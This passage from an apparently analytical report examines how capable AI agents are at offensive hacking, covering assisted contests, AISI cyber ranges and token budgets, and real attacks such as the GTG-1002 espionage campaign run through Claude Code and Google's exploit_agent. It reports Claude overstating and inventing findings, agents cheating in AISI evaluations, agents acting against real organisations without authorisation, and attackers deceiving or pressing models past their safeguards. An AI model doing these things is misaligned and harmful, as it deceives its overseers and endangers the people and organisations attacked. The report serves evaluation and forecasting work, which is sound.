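The security companies Wiz and Irregular varied a simpler kind of help, telling the agent which site to attack. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted ten website exercises based on real incidents. When told which site to attack, the agents solved nine of the ten, and each success cost less than $10 on average, including the failed runs. On three of the nine, they succeeded in only 30–60% of runs. At 30%, five attempts would give an attacker about an 83% chance of at least one success.

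The researchers then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the exercises and asked them to find whatever they could. The agents solved fewer than nine exercises, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They moved between sites and tested superficial problems, whereas the human tester concentrated on promising signs. Each success still cost no more than $10, so an attacker who can afford many attempts could succeed without giving the agents specific targets, though at greater expense.

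This kind of help may also be easy to automate. A scaffold that starts a separate agent on each site would restore much of the focus that a person had provided, though Wiz and Irregular did not test one. Even the broad version of the exercise gave the agents a narrower search than a criminal choosing a victim would face, because the researchers had selected the domain and the agents knew there were flags to find. Irregular says that without a clear sign of success like a flag, agents exaggerate minor findings and struggle to recognise what matters.

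In a real investigation, human input seems to have made the agent perform worse. After Wiz detected suspicious activity at a customer, investigators gave an agent three leads from an initial scan to find out how the intruder had got in. The agent took about 500 actions over an hour, stayed with those leads and found nothing. A human investigator then started again with a much broader search and found the entry point in about five minutes.

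Irregular concludes that an agent given partial results may confine itself to them. That is plausible, but the evidence is one case, and the comparison was uneven because the human had watched the agent fail before starting. Nobody ran the agent again without the partial results, so it might have failed even without them.

### The NeuroGrid contest

A much larger comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest that the training company Hack The Box ran in November 2025. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight that each attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

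Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI-assisted teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human teams. It divided the AI-assisted teams' solve rate by the human teams' for each challenge and averaged the results, so a challenge that hardly any human team solved can raise the average considerably. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rate was 27% for AI-assisted teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

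The advantage shrank among better teams, from 3.2 times overall to 1.69 times in the top 5% of each group. This resembles the larger estimated gain for novices in RAND's trial, but part of the drop is arithmetic, because a group that already solves 60% of the challenges cannot be beaten by a factor of more than 1.67. The top 5% of 120 teams is also only six teams.

The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. This is weaker evidence of a human advantage than it looks, because there were 958 human teams and only 120 AI-assisted ones, and the best of a larger group tends to be more exceptional. Still, there were three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved, so those were beyond what the entrants could do with AI at the time.

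Accounts of the contest differ on whether AI-assisted teams were faster overall. Hack The Box compared median times across all teams that solved a challenge and reports that AI-assisted teams were 43% faster. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average. A few very slow solutions can raise a mean without moving a median, which may explain the difference. Both report that the leading AI-assisted teams were several times faster than the leading human teams.

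The larger problem is that the teams chose their own category. Teams that connect an AI agent to a contest are probably more committed than the average entrant, and may be more skilled. Suppose that 85% of serious teams and 20% of casual teams solve something, with or without AI. If 40% of the human teams and 82% of the AI-assisted teams are serious, then 46% of the human teams and 73% of the AI-assisted teams will solve something, which matches the contest's actual results. The completion rates alone therefore can't rule out that AI had no effect in NeuroGrid, though the example doesn't show that it had none. RAND avoided this problem by assigning people to groups at random.

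Contest results can also hide how much human work went into an AI system beforehand, because a scoreboard doesn't record it. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that in two earlier contests organised by Palisade Research, one AI team spent about 500 hours building its system, while another spent 17 hours adjusting prompts for existing tools.

NeuroGrid also had no category for agents running without people, so even a perfectly fair version would measure uplift rather than what the agents could do alone.

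### When human help raises or lowers the result

These experiments use different tasks and measures, so their results do not combine into a single estimate of the effect of human help. Together they show that the effect varies greatly and can be negative, depending on the person's skill, the model's generation and how well specified the task is.

The campus contest shows the importance of skill most clearly. Users with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27% for less experienced users. Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so this measure partly reflects hacking ability. Participants who resubmitted the same puzzle in the hope of a better answer had a 13% success rate.

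Skilled help could also improve the agent that had outperformed most of these people. Its developers watched and advised it as it retried the five puzzles it had failed. Together they solved two more, raising the score from 4,900 to 5,700 points, enough for first place. In one case, a person with relevant experience stopped the agent from repeatedly trying to run a program that could not run in its environment, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested that it examine more of the code. The file removed an obstacle, while the other two interventions supplied judgement that the agent lacked. The developers did not give the agent another unassisted attempt for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from trying again.

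A newer model may need less help, as RAND's retest suggests, but it may also use help better. Kettle's hint about an unpublished technique misled older models but helped a newer one. The value of human help therefore doesn't necessarily shrink steadily with each release, and an estimate from one generation of models may be wrong about whether help improves or worsens the next generation's performance.

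Task specification also affects results. Three models completed Mamun and colleagues' first exercise when given a complete plan, and naming the target at least halved the cost of success for Irregular's agents. In Wiz's investigation, incomplete leads may have made success harder by excluding the right answer. A forecaster who applies the same discount to every assisted result will therefore overrate a model that followed an expert's solution and underrate one that had to work through a novice.

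## Tests of agents working alone and why they can understate ability

Experiments that add or remove human help are still uncommon. More often, testers give an agent a goal, leave it alone and record whether it succeeds. This removes live steering and most prepared help, so it comes close to measuring unassisted capability. But testers still choose how long the agent may work, what software surrounds it and what it attacks, and these choices can change the result as much as a human helper can.

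### How AISI estimates a time horizon

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a collection of self-contained hacking tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, then related each model's success rate to task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, though the model may take more or less time than an expert.

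AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to keep the results comparable over time. It also uses a simple scaffold, and it acknowledges that both choices understate what the models can do. The 80% threshold gives a shorter horizon than a 50% threshold would, because models tend to fail more often on longer tasks.

To estimate the rate of progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Leaving out any single model moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded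 both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

By then the tasks were becoming too easy. Only six take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. When a model hardly ever fails, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The test with the limit is therefore useful for comparing models but gives a poor estimate of the most they can do.

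METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes a similar shortage of long tasks in software engineering, for which METR, a research nonprofit, estimates time horizons. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Because software engineering overlaps with hacking, METR's short doubling time makes it less likely that AISI's fast doubling is a quirk of its own tasks. However, the 27-hour figure is not comparable with AISI's horizons, because METR uses a 50% threshold and different tasks.

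### Complete attacks on practice networks

Short tasks test one skill at a time, but an intruder has to link many steps. AISI built a cyber range, "The Last Ones", that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished and completed 16 steps on average.

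Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across its ten attempts, so the seven failures averaged about 18. A test that counted only complete attacks would give those seven runs no credit, but they could still be useful to an attacker willing to take over halfway.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts with each version are too few to establish an improvement, because two versions with the same true success rate of about 50% would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Results on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, are better evidence of improvement. AISI reports that the later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, after every earlier model had failed. The first version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the office network, so its failure showed almost nothing about how well it could attack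 the equipment.

### A hardened network with no planted route

Both of those ranges had weak defences. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network that had been through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Two OpenAI models solved it without human help in every completed run.

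| Model | Complete attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Headlines reported the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, but the same model's median run took almost three times as long. GPT-6.2 Astra's success in all 12 runs is more useful for a forecast. If its true success rate on this range were 75%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time. The test is therefore evidence of reliability, which a single demonstration cannot provide.

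How the models got in is also evidence about which tasks still need people. In Kettle's research, and in several other assisted demonstrations, specialists contributed most by framing ideas and noticing which odd results mattered. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both Astra models treated Zero Energy as an open problem, formed and tested hypotheses, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. It thinks the results support OpenAI's classification of the models as "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI says a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

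A configuration mistake weakens the result because it gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. Thesis9 reports that AISI treats the runs as starting from an existing foothold, so they are poor evidence that the models could have broken in from outside. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching and responding. It was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant less to search but also fewer possible ways in.

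GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is also inconclusive, since the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, as AISI notes. AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what the models can do on that network, but they might do worse against a real company.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also cautions that the tests ran with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. A criminal would have to get past those safeguards or use a model without them. In July, AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held, a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra would be available for download between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its finding does not predict whether open models will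 repeat the most recent jumps in performance.

Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so these ratings are an imperfect guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Time horizons have a similar weakness, because they measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human.

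AISI has also used frontier models to search for security problems in a staging copy of its own research platform, in a defended cloud environment. In two weeks, the models helped uncover several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But AISI's engineering and security teams ran the search, so this was an assisted demonstration, not a test of an agent working alone.

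### What a larger budget reveals

The gap between what models achieve in these tests and what they can do is large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models with up to 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the usual limit. With the larger budget, the 80% time horizon of the most capable models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

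A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first because they usually need the most tokens. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the time a person would need with the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

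Suppose an agent needs 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and proportionally more for longer tasks. If a test limits it to 2.5 million tokens, the agent can finish tasks that take a person up to two and a half hours but will fail all longer ones, however skilled it is. Its ability will seem to collapse at two and a half hours because the agent runs out of tokens there.

The token limit was probably not the only obstacle. If it had been, a budget 20 times as large should have extended the horizon at least 20-fold, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. On longer tasks, the models may have made mistakes that extra tokens could not fix. The tasks may also have been too easy to show the full gain, since a 14-hour horizon is longer than the longest task.

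Larger budgets have not always helped this much. Older models often lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that since November 2025 the leading models have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as testers typically allowed. A fixed limit therefore understates the newest models' ability most, which makes progress look slower than it is. Among models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a four-month doubling time to two and a half months.

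Each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the last few points on a hard task can be expensive. The amounts are still small for a criminal. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60.

Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it works. On a set of health questions, where feedback is weaker, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Agents attacking a live network might also gain less from long runs than agents on a practice range, because each check could set off an alarm.

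### Opening the work to outsiders

A better scaffold can close part of the elicitation gap too, but the testers may not think of it. Palisade Research crowdsourced this work by letting outsiders enter AI systems in two hacking contests, with $7,500 in total prizes. AI teams reached the top 5% in a contest with about 400 teams and the top 10% in one with about 8,000. The contests also provided many human completion times at little cost. From these times, Palisade estimated that agents could reliably solve challenges that took the median human participant up to an hour. An expert would probably need less time for them, so this hour is not equivalent to an hour in AISI's tests.

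Crowdsourcing works because only one team has to find the method that everyone else missed. The winning result is therefore the best of many attempts to prepare the model. It is a reasonable estimate of what a determined attacker could get from a model, but it probably overstates what the model would do in a generic scaffold.

Security companies can prepare agents even more heavily. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, Armadin co-founder David Slater says the company's agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks through additional training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI-run attack simulations, so it benefits from the claim. If the claim is right, an unmodified model's published benchmark score could be well below what a skilled team can achieve with it in a month.

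### When an attacker can try again

An 80% success threshold excludes a task that an agent completes in 5% of attempts, although that may be often enough for a criminal. If each attempt costs $10, about AISI's average, then the expected cost per success, a measure Irregular uses, is $10 ÷ 0.05, or $200. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 90% after 45 attempts, at a cost of $450.

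A larger token budget can raise a model's success rate but also make each success more expensive. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the cost of an attempt rises in proportion to the budget, from $0.40 to $10, the cost per success rises from $8 to about $33. An attacker with many targets might then prefer many short attempts, while one with a single chance would pay for the long attempt. On difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell at first as the budget grew, then rose because the extra tokens prolonged runs that had already gone wrong.

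Repeated attempts are also less useful if they tend to fail for the same reason. A 5% average success rate might mean that the agent always succeeds against one company in 20 and never against the other 19. Attacking the same company 45 times would then usually achieve nothing, but attacking 45 different companies would still give about a 90% chance of at least one victim.

Detection can matter more than cost. Suppose each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting defenders, who then lock the attacker out permanently. With a 5% success rate per attempt, the chance of ever succeeding is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 34%, no matter how much the attacker can spend. If half of the failures alerted defenders, the chance would be about 10%. For this reason, Irregular considers its measure less suitable for a state group attacking one particular organisation, where a single failure may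 permanently end the chance of getting in.

### What the tests leave out

Other features of the tests make agents look more capable than they would be against a real company. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were small networks without active defenders or defensive software, and the agents already had access when they started. The tests also didn't penalize agents for actions that would normally set off an alert. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

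An agent's success rate can be much higher when a test starts it inside the network than when it has to break in first. If an agent takes over a network in 60% of attempts once it is inside, but can get into only one company in five, its chance against a particular company is 12%. The correction is smaller for an attacker who already has a stolen password, for whom a test that starts inside may be more realistic than one that starts outside.

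Counting successes without reading the record of each run could overstate an agent's ability, even when nobody has helped it. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that takes a shortcut to the answer gets credit for an attack it may not be able to carry out.

Precautions can lower an agent's score. In one AISI test in July 2026, agents acted against real organisations without authorisation. Testers can reduce that danger by cutting off internet access, as AISI did for Zero Energy. This may have put the agents there at a disadvantage, because a criminal's agent could go online to look up documentation or download tools.

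Even with better ranges, much of the question remains unmeasured. Slater told Axios in mid-2026 that tests covered only the most basic capabilities and were very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Zero Energy has since addressed part of that criticism by removing the planted route and adding stronger controls, but it has not shown whether an agent can avoid human defenders, keep its access for weeks or cause serious damage.

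### Why the two kinds of evidence do not bracket the answer

A test with a low token limit would give a lower bound on what an agent can do alone, and an assisted demonstration would give an upper bound, if both used the same model against the same target, the human help could only improve the result, and the agent's budget was the only other difference. Published tests and demonstrations rarely meet these conditions.

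For example, suppose an agent with ample tokens would break into a well-defended company in 20% of attempts. On a practice network without defenders, it might succeed 80% of the time, and a token limit might reduce that to 40%, which is still twice the true rate for the company. A stricter limit might reduce the score to 8%, and the test would then understate the danger. Readers can't tell from the published score alone whether the lack of defenders or the token limit distorted it more.

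An assisted demonstration can also overstate or understate what an agent can do alone. A specialist might raise the same agent's success rate against the company to 90%, while a novice who passed messages between a chatbot and a computer might achieve 5%. In RAND's retest, agents solved attack chains that nearly all of the trial's participants had failed to solve with chatbots, although the agents also had newer models. A forecaster who treated the participants' results as an upper bound would have greatly underestimated the agents.

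Demonstrations and tests are also hard to compare because they often use different generations of models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt in November. An assisted attack with the older model could easily have been less impressive than an unassisted attack with the newer one.

To get real bounds, testers would have to run the same model on the same network at several budgets, with and without a specialist, while defenders responded. They could then see whether success was still rising when the budget ran out and how much it fell without the specialist. As a step toward this, AISI plans to test agents that start outside the network separately from agents that already have a foothold in the next version of Zero Energy, according to Thesis9. This should show how much the accidental head start contributed.

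## Attacks by criminals and states that used AI

Real attacks involve live defenders and someone who wants to do damage, but attackers do not run them as experiments or publish how they divided the work between people and AI. Most public accounts come from companies that sell AI models or investigate break-ins, and each company sees only part of an attack.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations in several countries. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. If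 that means three to six, the group got into about 10–20% of its targets, though there may have been successes that Anthropic could not confirm.

The operators had built a scaffold around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to copies of the model and tracked the results. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source software. After a person entered a target, Claude examined the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its likely value as intelligence.

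People returned at a few points to approve the move from examining a target to attacking it, authorise the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and decide which data to take and keep. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and analysing a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes on the review.

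Operators had to check Claude's work because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by listing credentials that did not work or presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but attackers can probably automate some of the checking. A program can test a password by trying it, much as Kettle's fixed code tested whether his agents' attacks had worked. Recognising whether a document is secret or valuable is harder to automate, so spies may need human reviewers for longer than criminals who only want working passwords.

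### What the 80–90% counts

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign's tactical operations independently and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. It says it based the estimate on the campaign's speed, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, but it does not give a formula or say what it counted as one operation.

The figure is unlikely to be a simple count of requests. At its busiest, the system performed several operations per second. At two per second, it would perform 7,200 in an hour, and an operator's ten decisions in that hour would be about 0.1% of the total. The figure also does not match the timed examples, in which people supplied about 3–5% of the combined working time. Anthropic may have included time that people spent on other things, such as starting each campaign, or made a rough overall judgement.

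The word "tactical" also leaves out much of what people did. They chose the victims, built the scaffold and decided the operation's purpose. Because they kept several of the most important decisions, their share would be larger in a count of decisions than in a count of actions.

Even an exact percentage would not show whether Claude could have continued without the approvals. That depends on how often the operators rejected or changed its proposals, which Anthropic does not report. If, for example, they approved 98 of 100 proposed attacks unchanged, removing the review would have made little difference. If they rejected 40 because Claude had misread the evidence, an unattended version would have wasted many more attempts and given defenders more chances to notice.

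The operators may have required approvals for political reasons, not to compensate for a weakness in the model. An intelligence service has reason to control which foreign government it breaks into and when, however good its tools are. The operators also had to deceive Claude about the purpose of the work before it would take part. They could have skipped that step with a model that had no safeguards, so the deception is not evidence that Claude needed help with the hacking.

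### What outsiders could check

Anthropic's report names no victims and includes no logs, prompts or technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other investigators could use to look for the same activity. Outsiders therefore can't count the operations themselves or check how many times an operator corrected the model between approvals.

Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude. If a member of the group broke into a machine by hand or used a different model, Anthropic's records would omit that work, and the AI's share would look too high. Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams after collecting the intelligence it wanted, and the percentage probably excludes those teams' work too.

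Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how readers interpret the case, since it argues in the same report that the abilities the attackers exploited make Claude crucial for defence. But the report also discloses unflattering facts, including that the attackers deceived Claude and that Claude invented results. These disclosures make it less likely that Anthropic simply exaggerated, though they don't make the 80–90% figure any more precise.

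Anthropic published more about the campaign in June 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) write that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and that Claude executed commands itself and chose what to do next. They counted 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of less dangerous attackers had used, and concluded that the scaffold set the group apart. This partly answers the question about human direction, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from the same company and apparently the same records.

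For forecasting, the campaign is best treated as a case in which the group gave Claude extensive help beforehand but steered it little during the attacks. It is better evidence of what a well-funded group could do with a few hours of supervision than of what Claude could have done given only a general goal. The approvals took minutes, though, so they would hardly have limited how many organisations the group could attack.

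### Accounts that Anthropic banned

The espionage campaign was far from typical of the misuse that Anthropic detected. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, to classify what each account had used Claude for.

About 69% of the 832 accounts had used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between machines inside a network, which is a large part of what GTG-1002 automated. Four-fifths had misused Claude Code, so most of these people had access to an agent but apparently used it mainly to write software. Guru and colleagues found that this pattern changed little over the year, although requests for help inside networks became somewhat more common.

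They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score adds up the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the attacker wanted, and the actual or potential impact. Someone who built working malware but never used it could therefore score highly. Guru and colleagues say the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, and that better detection may explain part of the increase. The increase is evidence that people were asking Claude for more dangerous things, but it doesn't show that more attacks worked.

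The researchers chose banned accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail to classify, so the sample is not a random selection of the accounts that Anthropic banned, or of attackers in general. They could not include people whom Anthropic never detected, or people who used another company's model or a downloaded one. Attackers who hid their purpose well are probably under-represented, and they may include some of the most skilled.

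The records also show what attackers wanted from Claude more clearly than how closely they supervised it. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has categories for stealing passwords and copying files but none for an agent choosing its own next step. Two accounts could have identical entries even if one user approved every command and the other let the agent run unsupervised overnight.

### Whether the attacker's skill still matters

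Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score. The correlation was 0.28, so a straight-line relationship between the two would explain about 8% of the variation in either. This appears to conflict with a finding by Talos, Cisco's security research group, that skill largely determines how effectively an attacker can use AI and how much impact the attacker has.

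Talos worked from prompt logs and other files that attackers had left on computers running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. In one case, someone with little understanding of programming used a model to build software for flooding websites with traffic. This person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The software basically worked, but the person had to keep persuading the model to fix and extend it because the model had begun to object.

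Another operator ran a system that checked which of tens of millions of email addresses were still in use. The operator knew a lot about bulk email but little about software, and sometimes told the AI only "u do it". The AI built most of the system, and much of the later work was repairing faults it had introduced. The operator steered the AI live, noticing implausible statistics and pushing it to find the cause. A complete novice might have accepted the false numbers.

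In a third case, which involved harvesting passwords and other secrets from vulnerable websites, Talos recovered no conversation, but it did recover the operator's standing instructions and a list of 121 kinds of command that the operator had approved in advance. The instructions told the AI to start several research agents before writing code for any service. These files show how a person can approve commands in advance instead of during the operation, but not how often the operator still intervened. The tools used public research on a known flaw, and some of their features did not work as advertised.

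The two findings about skill are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Anthropic's score partly reflects how much the model contributed, which may be large because the attacker could contribute little. Talos judged the quality of the attackers' results, and an expert can get much better results from the same model. Anthropic's sample also included only people whose activity was serious enough to get them banned and detailed enough to classify. This limited the range of skill in the sample, which could weaken the correlation.

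Neither study compared these attackers with similar people working without AI, so neither measured uplift. Talos saw only attackers who had left files where researchers could find them, so careless people are probably over-represented. Researchers could not always tell from the files whether an attack had worked or even taken place.

Talos's finding suggests that human knowledge contributed to many of the attacks in these records. It is weaker evidence about agents that carry out attacks themselves, because many of the people Talos studied were using AI to write and repair software. The agent in RAND's retest needed no expert prompts, so human skill may matter less once a person stops directing the work, at least against weakly defended targets.

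### Google's reports through 2026

Google's series of reports on attackers' use of AI shows how its assessment changed. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had become more productive in late 2025 by using AI to research targets, deceive people and develop malware. In April, Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence work, still said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not been widely observed, according to *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

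In May Google announced the first case it knew of in which criminals had used AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals planned to use it against many targets, but that their own errors probably interfered. Google told the software's maintainers about the flaw, and they issued a patch. The case is good evidence that AI can help with one of the hardest parts of an attack, though a working exploit does not guarantee a successful campaign.

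By September, Google was reporting attackers who used agents to carry out parts of their operations. According to CyberInsider, one criminal used a system of several agents to build and launch a large credential theft operation in less than six hours. In an intrusion earlier in the year, the attacker gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions prepared in advance. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's incident response unit Mandiant, describes AI in such attacks as a participant and no longer just an adviser. The six-hour figure does not show how many of those hours required a person.

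At the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on responding to highly automated intrusions by attackers using ready-made agent frameworks. ARTEX is an open-source scaffold for penetration testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors (Markovic, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). These cases confirm that criminals reuse other people's scaffolds.

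The series does not consistently measure how common such attacks are. The May report (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) drew on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, activity involving Google's Gemini models, and the group's own research. Those sources miss intrusions that nobody noticed and many in which the victim never called Mandiant. They may also miss attackers who run downloaded models on private machines. Google's analysts probably looked harder for agents as the year went on, which would make the increase look faster than it was. Any case described in these reports as the "first" is the first that Google found, so the real first could have been months earlier.

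### exploit_agent

Google's November report describes a system that its analysts found on an exposed server and named exploit_agent. The operator had also left data stolen from victims on the server. The system monitors popular web applications for security patches, compares the code before and after each patch to find the flaw, then writes an exploit and runs it. It uses several agents and both leading commercial models and models running on the operator's own equipment.

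Otto describes the operation as the first cyberattack that Google's analysts believe AI ran from start to finish without human involvement. The passage that Otto and Markovic quote from Google makes a narrower claim, that attackers had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time". After an exploit works, the attacker usually goes on to explore the network, steal passwords and take data. The server held scripts for some of those jobs, but neither Otto nor Markovic says whether the agents or a person ran them.

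The stolen data shows that the operator had victims, but the operator might have attacked some of them by hand. A campaign investigated by Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, shows why this is a realistic possibility. A Chinese-speaking attacker used an agent, running on the DeepSeek model, that searched for targets, obtained exploits and began attacks without human intervention. But the impact that Unit 42 could confirm came from manual exploitation. If investigators had found only the agent and the stolen data, they might have credited the agent with the attacker's own work.

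Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*), so its success rate is unknown. Matthews also reports that some AI-generated exploits failed, but this was a general remark about such tools. The system was described as a "pilot" in a comment in one of its configuration files, so the operator may still have been testing it.

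Vendors had also already patched the flaws. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told Matthews that attackers were mostly still going after known problems that nobody had fixed, "just with much greater speed and scale". A site that installed the patch before the system finished its exploit would have been safe from that attack, but the system could leave sites less time to patch.

Forecasters already had reason to think agents could do this, because models in Xiao and colleagues' tests had turned some Firefox and Windows patches into working exploits. Many web applications are probably easier targets than Firefox or Windows. The news from Google should therefore have changed forecasts of capability only slightly, but forecasts of use much more, because it showed that somebody had connected these abilities into a system for attacking real organisations without human approvals.

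The system ran unattended, but people had designed the sequence of steps, chosen the models, supplied the access keys and set up the server. Google's data on victims suggests a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education sites, so somebody probably chose the kind of target too. By the definitions used here, this is prepared help, so exploit_agent does not demonstrate unassisted capability. It can still be autonomous misuse, because once the operator has set it up, a vendor's announcement of a new patch is enough to start an attack.

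The cost of the models might not restrain such an operator either. Google found criminals stealing access to paid AI services, and Matthews reports that some victims received fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Cost estimates that assume the attacker pays for every token are too high for someone using a stolen account, who can make many more failed attempts than a tester with a budget.

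### Attacks that Wiz investigated

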